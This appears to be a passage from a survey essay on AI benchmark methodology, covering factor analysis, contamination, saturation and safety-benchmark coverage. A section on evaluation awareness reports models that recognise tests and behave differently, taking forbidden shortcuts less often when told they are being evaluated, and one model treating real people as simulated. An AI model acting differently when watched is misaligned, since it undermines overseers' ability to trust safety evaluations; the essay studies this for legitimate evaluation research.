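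*Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates, so this kind of ability isn't just accuracy on another scale. Suppose a test has two items of difficulty 0, one with discrimination 1 and the other with discrimination 2. A model that gets only the item with discrimination 2 right has an estimated ability of about 0.42, and a model that gets only the other item right has about −0.42, although both scored 50%.

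Epoch AI applies a similar S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale, even if they were released years apart and no single benchmark suits them all. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that a specialised model may score low on the index but be very capable in its own field. The size of the gaps between scores also depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in cleverness as the step from 85 to 100.

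### One factor or three

The simplest version of item response theory assumes a single ability. Factor analysis estimates how many there might be. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates across the models. If tests A and B correlate strongly, and so do C and D, but the two pairs correlate only weakly with each other, two hidden "factors" would explain the pattern. A test's "loading" on a factor shows how closely its scores follow that factor, and the method treats whatever the factors can't explain as error specific to the test. Researchers then name each factor based on the tests that load on it.

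In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variation in scores.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) first tried to explain the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests using four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but this produced negative variances, which are impossible. A statistical model with one general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably. The general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–50% in studies of people.

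Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of agents and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

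These results conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors were correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so the same data could also support a general factor with three branches. The three factors also fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. This isn't surprising, since the study had hardly more language models than tests. A second analysis, better suited to small samples, gave much the same three groups.

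The choice of tests explains some of the difference. Three of the four tests that define Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor measure how well a model predicts a passage of text. Ilić and Gignac included no such tests, so they couldn't have found that factor. Nine of their 12 scores came from subjects in MMLU, and they removed items that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, which makes a strong general factor more likely.

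The choice of models matters at least as much. Suppose one large model scores 90 in maths and 80 in reading, and another scores 80 in maths and 90 in reading. One small model scores 30 in maths and 20 in reading, and another scores 20 in maths and 30 in reading. Within each pair, the model that is better at maths is worse at reading, so someone who tested only the large models would conclude that the two subjects are negatively correlated. Across all four models, however, the correlation is 0.95, and a factor analysis would find one general ability.

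Burnell and colleagues' data came from HELM, whose models also differ widely in size. A group of leading models of similar strength might well show more specialisation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, note that these methods work well on people because human populations are fairly stable, whereas the population of AI systems changes with every batch of new models.

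### Is the general factor just size?

In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspected that the general factor was mostly a proxy for the number of parameters. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, and Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with size.

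Kearns sees opposite faults in two existing methods. Latent factor models, which social scientists use, account for errors specific to each test but not for model size. Scaling laws, which computer scientists use, predict performance from a model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. In a version by Ruan and colleagues, the first few principal components of the scores serve as the abilities. This method doesn't account for test error, so if an unusual answer format lowers some models' scores, it lowers their estimated abilities too.

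| | Source of the scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model | Abilities, plus test error | Size |
| Ruan and colleagues' scaling laws | Size affects abilities, which affect scores | Test error |
| Structured capabilities model | Size affects abilities, which affect scores, plus test error | |

Kearns's own "structured capabilities model" combines the two:

Ability = w × log(size) + remainder

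Score = S-curve of (loadings × abilities + test error)

The weight w differs between abilities, so some can grow faster with size than others. The remainder allows a model to be better or worse than expected for its size.

Kearns tested the approach on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. In an ordinary latent factor model, with straight lines instead of S-curves, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that differences in model size had made one factor falsely appear dominant.

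The thesis's results don't support that conclusion very well. Kearns also fitted a version with S-curves but without size, and its main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. So the S-curves seem to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The three factors in the structured model still follow size about as closely as the dominant factor did. Adding size improved two measures of fit that account for complexity, but made the plain measures of fit slightly worse.

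Size also leaves much of the agreement between tests unexplained. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Better training data could account for some of the rest. Even a factor closely related to size could measure something else, just as a vocabulary test measures vocabulary even though children's vocabularies grow with age.

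In a second experiment, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of scores on the left-out task to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model had the lowest error on 12 of the 19 tasks.

That lead over Ruan and colleagues' method could easily be luck. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The test didn't account for both methods predicting the same tasks. Pairing the published errors by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which still isn't significant, and about 70% of the improvement comes from a single task. The structured model is a sensible way to separate size, ability and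 error, but these experiments don't establish that it predicts better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

### ADeLe

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), starts with a fixed set of scales and rates how much each item demands on each one, whereas factor analysis infers abilities from a table of scores.

Of the 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to do it, both of which make an item harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+". A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess (75% for a question with four options).

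In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for it, a model has to track what she believes. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with quantities.

The team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions of each level with three examples. Five people rated a sample and then agreed on a single set of ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings.

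To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team take the items that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and find the level of demand at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. Llama 3.1 405B's estimated ability for knowledge of natural science was 4.3, and it answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Adding many more copies of the hardest items to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3. Adding or removing other models wouldn't change the estimate either, which is an advantage over factor analysis.

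The same scales describe the model and the item, so evaluators can compare the two. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the item demands 4.

To make their predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each of 15 models to estimate that model's chance of success on an item from the item's 19 ratings. They compared these programs with a language model they trained to make the same prediction from the text of the question. The table gives the average AUROC for each method, which measures how well it separated successes from failures (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation).

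| | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings have an advantage only on unfamiliar material. They were less useful for models that reason at length. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, probably because the collection had too few items hard enough to make o1 fail. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so the scales would need harder items and higher levels to be of much use with them. Zhou and colleagues have proposed a second set of levels, from 5 to "10+".

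Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure is probably the AUROC on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87, respectively), not the share of correct predictions.

The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark requires besides the one it is named for. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning required considerable ability on most of the other scales too. Several tests of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish between levels of ability.

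### Whether a factor deserves its name

A factor analysis can show that a set of scores has a simple structure, and evaluators can check a method's predictions on items it hasn't used. Neither shows that a factor labelled "reasoning" measures a model's ability to reason.

Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor includes GSM8K and other maths problems, as expected. But detecting toxic comments also loads strongly on it (0.83), while questions from the American law school entrance exam, which the team labelled as reasoning, load only weakly (0.46). The factor also correlated at 0.44 with whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. "Coping with exam instructions" might fit the loadings about as well as "reasoning", and the statistics don't show which name is right.

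*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends also running factor analysis on individual items, to check whether a benchmark measures the one ability it is meant to measure or picks up artefacts of formatting and contamination. This check can show that a factor has been misnamed, but a factor that passes could still reflect something other than its name suggests.

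The names of ADeLe's scales have a better basis, because anyone can read a scale's description and check whether an item fits it. But accurate predictions don't show that all 18 scales measure separate things. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set.

People can also use a name like "general capability" while disagreeing about its cause. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce much the same table of scores. Epoch AI regards the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't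 become exceptional at advanced maths.

If the general factor reflects a deep underlying ability, a model with a high index will probably do well at an unusual task, but if the factor is contingent on how developers train their models, that depends on whether the developer trained the model for something similar. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the results follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

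Naming what the scores measure will also be a problem if evaluators use these methods for character as well as ability. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes sets of items for traits such as suggestibility, which would be tested by seeing whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure. But a model might also change its answer because it was unsure of it, so "suggestibility" may be the wrong name for what the items measure.

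### Shorter benchmarks

Evaluators can use these patterns to shorten benchmarks without naming the abilities behind them. If many items give the same information about a model, evaluators can skip most of those items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on such "benchmark compression". On several well-known benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, researchers have come close to the full results with fewer than 20% of the items.

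One common method groups items that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, and tests a new model on one item from each group. Suppose 60 items fall into one group and 40 into another. If the model passes the item from the first group and fails the item from the second, its estimated score is 60%. In practice there are many more groups. Other methods choose items by their content, or run a small trial of the new model first.

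Adaptive tests choose each item in the light of the answers so far. In the two-parameter model, the information an item gives about ability is

Information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. With a discrimination of 1, such an item gives 0.25 units of information, while one that the model has a 5% chance of answering correctly gives about 0.05. An adaptive test therefore avoids items that are much too easy or too hard. Other methods, including Flash-HELM, determine when to stop testing.

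Ling and colleagues found no level of compression that is safe for every benchmark. A short version can preserve the overall ranking and still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Deciding which of the two is better may take nearly the whole benchmark. Adaptive tests give different models different items, which makes the results harder to compare. They also take longer to run, because the next item can't be chosen until the model has answered the previous one.

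Methods that rely on earlier models' answers can also fail on new models. When a new model is much better than its predecessors, a random sample of items may work about as well as a carefully chosen set. The survey suggests using short versions of benchmarks mainly for repeated checks during development, since researchers still need full results to compare their models with published scores.

Compression can also remove the items that matter most to a particular user. If every earlier model correctly answered a question about a dangerous drug interaction, that question doesn't distinguish between them, and a method that selects informative items will probably drop it. But a hospital would still want to know if the next model gets it wrong.

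## When models have seen, outgrown or recognised the test

A good benchmark can stop being informative even if it stays the same. Its questions may have been in a model's training data, or the leading models may all do so well that they score about the same. Some recent models also detect signs of a test and may behave differently as a result.

### How test questions get into training data

Developers train language models on text from across the web, where researchers also publish their benchmarks. The questions reappear in papers that quote them, in forum discussions of the answers, and in translated or reworded copies, so a model's training data can include the answers without anyone cheating.

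Some benchmarks are made from material that had long been public online, such as the bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench. A model developer could delete every copy of the SWE-bench file from the training data and still leave the fixes in the projects' own code.

How much a leak inflates a score depends on how many test items leaked and how well the model remembers them. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the items and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%, eight points above its score on the items it hasn't memorised. The inflation is easy to correct if someone knows which items were memorised, but usually nobody does.

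### Looking for contamination

The obvious way to check whether a model has seen a test is to search its training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Only the developer can do this when the data is secret, and the search misses questions that someone has reworded or translated. It can also raise false alarms. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so nearly every model has been trained on them, but not necessarily on the questions. Some benchmark makers put an odd string of characters, called a canary, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from the training data. This doesn't work if somebody copies the questions without the string.

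Outsiders can instead write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored almost the same on both sets.

Comparing scores on old and new questions is only fair if both sets are equally hard. The models that lost 11 to 14 points on the recreated ImageNet hadn't trained on the original test images, and their average accuracy didn't fall at all on the easiest selection of new images. The large drop was mostly due to a difference in difficulty, but seen alone it could be mistaken for a sign of contamination.

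In a newer experiment, researchers showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of SWE-bench, and asked which files needed changing without letting it look at the code. The reports alone gave it too little information to do the job properly, yet it did about three times as well as on bug reports from two other collections. That looks a lot like memory, though perhaps not of the benchmark itself. SWE-bench draws on famous projects such as Django, and an experienced programmer might also guess the right file more often in Django than in an unfamiliar project.

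Likelihood tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to a benchmark's text, since models tend to assign unusually high probabilities to text they were trained on. One version compares the published order of the benchmark's items with, say, 99 random shuffles. A model that wasn't trained on the published file is no more likely to favour its order than any other, so the chance that it gives that order the highest probability of all 100 is 1%. But the test needs probabilities that many companies don't provide, and it doesn't detect training on the same questions in a different order.

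All these methods are better at finding contamination than at ruling it out.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound. It became the standard coding test for new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

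The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

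That makes about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If these tasks can't be passed without information missing from their descriptions, a model without that information could score at most about 84%. Models have since scored above 90%, so either they had some of that information, or fewer tasks are impossible than the audit implies, or both. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of tasks are bad, which would allow such scores.

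OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. A judge model rated how much each model revealed. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini reproduced one code change, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's identification number. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model could recall, so these results can't show how many points memorisation added to the models' scores.

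GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. This is less clearly a case of having seen the test, because a programmer who followed Django's release notes could have known the same thing. But a company with private code would learn little from this result about how the model handles an unfamiliar bug.

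There were two other reasons, besides contamination, to read the scores cautiously. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI and rated its contamination risk as high, found that it consists mainly of simple fixes in familiar projects. A fix can also pass the tests without being acceptable. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review fixes that the automatic grader had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of those fixes.

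Agents can also find an answer during the test, so Epoch AI runs the benchmark without network access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human programmer's fix.

OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The newer tasks did little to address OpenAI's other complaint, faulty tests. SWE-bench Pro had plenty of them, which is why Dan and colleagues had to repair it. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious problems in about 30% of the public tasks.

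### When every leading model gets the same score

A benchmark can also become less useful because models really have learned to do its tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score anyone could expect. If the scores are equally close but still low, the paper calls the benchmark "stagnated", since the scores of better models may yet spread out again.

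They measure this with an index based on the best and fifth-best scores:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as if each test had the square root of its number of items, so a test with 1,000 items counts as one with about 32. Three invented benchmarks of 1,000 items each illustrate how much this matters.

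| Best score | Fifth-best score | Index, counting 32 items | Index, counting all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 0.79 | under 0.01 |
| 12% | 10% | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 74% | 55% | 0.07 | under 0.01 |

The first benchmark is highly saturated by one calculation and not at all by the other. The second has the highest index of the three, although its best model fails 88% of the questions. The index only measures how close the scores are, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

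Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, 14 of them very high. That count depends a good deal on using the square root of the number of items. When they used the full number instead, the benchmarks' order changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five categories. The square root also seems too steep a discount in at least one case. Miller found that DROP's 9,622 questions were worth about 1,000 independent ones, whereas the square root would count them as 98.

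Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. That difference wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis that considered many factors together. The other was size. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because their smaller standard error gives them a lower saturation index for the same gap in scores.

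Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests resisted saturation better than others of a similar age.

If a school maths benchmark is sound but saturated, meaning that every leading model gets nearly everything right, then the models can do school maths and researchers can move on. Saturation is more worrying when scores bunch together because the test is too small or too crude to pick up differences that a user would notice.

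Scores on a hard benchmark can rise quickly. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, the best score in Phan and colleagues' paper of early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Fable 5.2 had tools. The starting score was also low partly because the makers had rejected questions that the models of the time could answer. Even so, a rise of 66 points in under two years is large, and it leaves at most 26 points for future models to gain. The useful range may be smaller than that, because the answer keys could be wrong for some of the questions that models miss.

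### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Part of its training consists of graded tasks, so it can learn which behaviour scores well in situations that look like tests. Its training data probably also includes a great deal about how researchers test AI. If an email inbox contains exactly one suspicious message and a convenient chance to misuse it, the model may conclude that the scenario is staged. It might then behave as it thinks the graders want, or take a risk because it believes that no real person could get hurt.

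Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

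A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own measure is stricter. It uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and counts only the transcripts in which awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

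Evaluators need that estimate to interpret a result. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of runs when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, the evaluator will see a rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. In real use, where the model seldom has reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 40%. If the model behaves the same either way, how often it suspects a test doesn't affect the result.

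The direct way to measure how test awareness affects a model is to run the same task with and without a notice that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Although this was a quick experiment on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative, the 27-point fall for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

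OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but when it was told what the test was for, its success rate rose or fell substantially depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

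The two findings may fit together, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour described the benchmark as measuring behaviour and so partly revealed its purpose. In both experiments, the model's behaviour seems to depend on what it infers the graders are looking for. A model that misclassifies a test of caution as a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work, and its score would then understate its safety.

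Evaluation awareness can therefore bias a safety score in either direction, so evaluators can't assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests. They also shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought that nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, advise treating such behaviour as important evidence. They studied a case in which a model decided, for bad reasons, that the real people affected by its actions were simulated.

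### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions secret is the most popular protection against contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, and they warn against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal even a fairly large benefit. Secrecy is also meant to keep answers out of the training data, so a private test can still become saturated as models get better at the task.

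Keeping test questions secret also makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders found many of the faults in public benchmarks by reading the questions, but with a secret set they have to trust whoever holds it. The questions may not stay secret either, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company's computers. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. A sensible compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and let independent reviewers see the rest.

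Renewing a benchmark regularly, as LiveBench does, avoids some of these problems, because evaluators can test a model on questions written after its training ended and publish them afterwards. But scores from different months are hard to compare. If the best score falls from 70% to 66%, the new questions may just be harder. Exam boards deal with this by repeating some old questions in each new paper, but in a benchmark the repeated questions are the ones most likely to leak. Evaluators could instead rerun older models on every new batch, but this costs money and becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model.

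Harder tests restore the gaps between models for a while, but choosing questions because models fail them also selects for faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong answer keys, and the makers keep only those where a strong model's answer differs from the key. If the model correctly answers 90% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those survive, and so do nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 34%. OpenAI's audit found a similar concentration of faulty tasks because it looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with. Very hard questions are also hard to check, since few people can answer them.

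Akhtar and colleagues also recommend larger tests, published margins of error, and rules set in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Such rules take little effort to write and would prevent some disputes. For example, the makers of SWE-bench Verified could have decided in 2024 what evidence of contamination would end its use, before any company relied on the score to sell its products.

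None of this helps much with evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise even a new, secret test by its artificial setting. More realistic tests should help, and so should repeating a test with different stated purposes to see how much the results change. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is more informative, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap. But this comparison requires records of what customers' agents did, which outside researchers can rarely see.

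## What society needs to know and what benchmark suites cover

A school considering a chatbot for its pupils needs to know which pupils it could harm, in what kinds of conversation, how often, and who would be responsible. Regulators have the same questions about a whole population. People who may never use a model but are affected by it, such as job applicants whose letters it sorts, have these questions too.

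Most safety benchmarks can't settle these questions because they consist of isolated prompts. An evaluator sends a model dangerous or loaded requests and counts the acceptable answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on single exchanges. Evaluators can't determine who is responsible for a harm by prompting a model, so HELM left accountability out of its grid.

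A refusal rate also doesn't show how many people make such requests. Yu and colleagues suggest combining it with data on real use:

Estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench, a collection of requests that regulations or company policies forbid, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

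| | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

(Yu and colleagues print about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't follow from their formula and put the two in the wrong order. The table has the corrected figures.)

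The model refuses requests about violence least often, but by this estimate it answers six times as many sexual requests as violent ones. The estimate is rough because real requests on a subject are probably milder than benchmark requests. It also counts a crude joke the same as a threat to life.

Yu and colleagues' second example includes severity. They wrote mental-health scenarios for American teenagers, graded several models' responses, and weighted the shortcomings by how serious the scenario was and how many teenagers probably have such conversations. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the "good" threshold 12.5% of the time. OpenAI's model had about 14 times the estimated potential harm, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Per conversation, OpenAI's model did better (0.34 versus 0.52, where lower is better),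 so an ordinary leaderboard would rank it above Anthropic's.

A parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation, and a health ministry deciding where to act needs the total. The estimated total depends on several guesses, such as how often teenagers ask for this kind of advice, so the factor of 14 is only an illustration.

### An audit against the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning severe harm on the scale of the whole Union. A Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. It lists capabilities (things a model can do, such as finding security holes in software) and propensities (things it tends to do, such as making up facts). It also covers affordances, or ways a model's setting makes some outcomes more likely.

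Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well popular benchmarks cover the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities. They read five leading developers' public reports to see which benchmarks the companies used, and chose six: MMLU, BBQ, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Experts then labelled 597 of the questions by hand, giving each as many labels as applied. Of three language models tested on the same task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts (κ was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities), so the team used it to label all 194,955 questions.

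| Category in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Processing images, sound and text | 9,502 |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Seeking power or resisting control | 15 |
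| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions had the hallucination label and 31.2% had the reliability label. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the Code requires. They are probably right, but the percentages are much less dependable than they seem.

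The zeros apply to six benchmarks, most of them exams. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they thought these had little to do with safety, although a model that programs well is closer to doing AI research. They found almost no questions on biological threats, but they had left out SecureBio's biological tests, which their own table lists among the benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Developers also have outside groups such as METR run specialised tests, often confidentially. Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential tests don't help the public hold companies to account, which is fair, but it doesn't mean that nobody tests for these risks.

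The audit counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, but the MMLU paper reported 15,908. The other 100,000 or so are almost certainly practice questions for training models, which are included in the MMLU download. If so, about half of the questions in the audit aren't part of any test.

The model also applied the labels loosely. Any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination, which put 88,648 of MMLU's questions in that category. Written descriptions of diagrams counted as processing images. The model labeled 245 questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, as being about controlling physical systems. It also labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 expert academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Exactly 1,852 of the exam's questions also got the hallucination label, which suggests a systematic error.

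The experts' sample of 597 questions is too small to show how well Gemini spots rare categories. Gemini found only five questions on autonomy among 194,955, so a sample that size would most likely contain none. The zero counts are still believable, since a school-style exam is unlikely to test whether a model hides its actions from its overseers.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories into four systemic risks and reported 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. The 88.2% consists mostly of questions on hallucination and bias, and they counted a question twice if it had both labels. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern manipulation itself, so the benchmarks cover manipulation about as little as loss of control.

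The number of questions is a crude measure of coverage. Evaluators might learn more about loss of control from one realistic task in which an agent could switch off its own monitoring than from ten thousand multiple-choice questions.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

New tests for neglected risks would help only if they measured those risks, and many existing safety benchmarks seem to measure something else. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety scores simply follow general ability. They used principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' results on 12 ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, into a single scale of general ability, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how strongly the models' positions on this scale correlated with their safety scores, which they arranged so that higher always meant safer.

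| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Lack of social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Lack of social bias | −0.37 |
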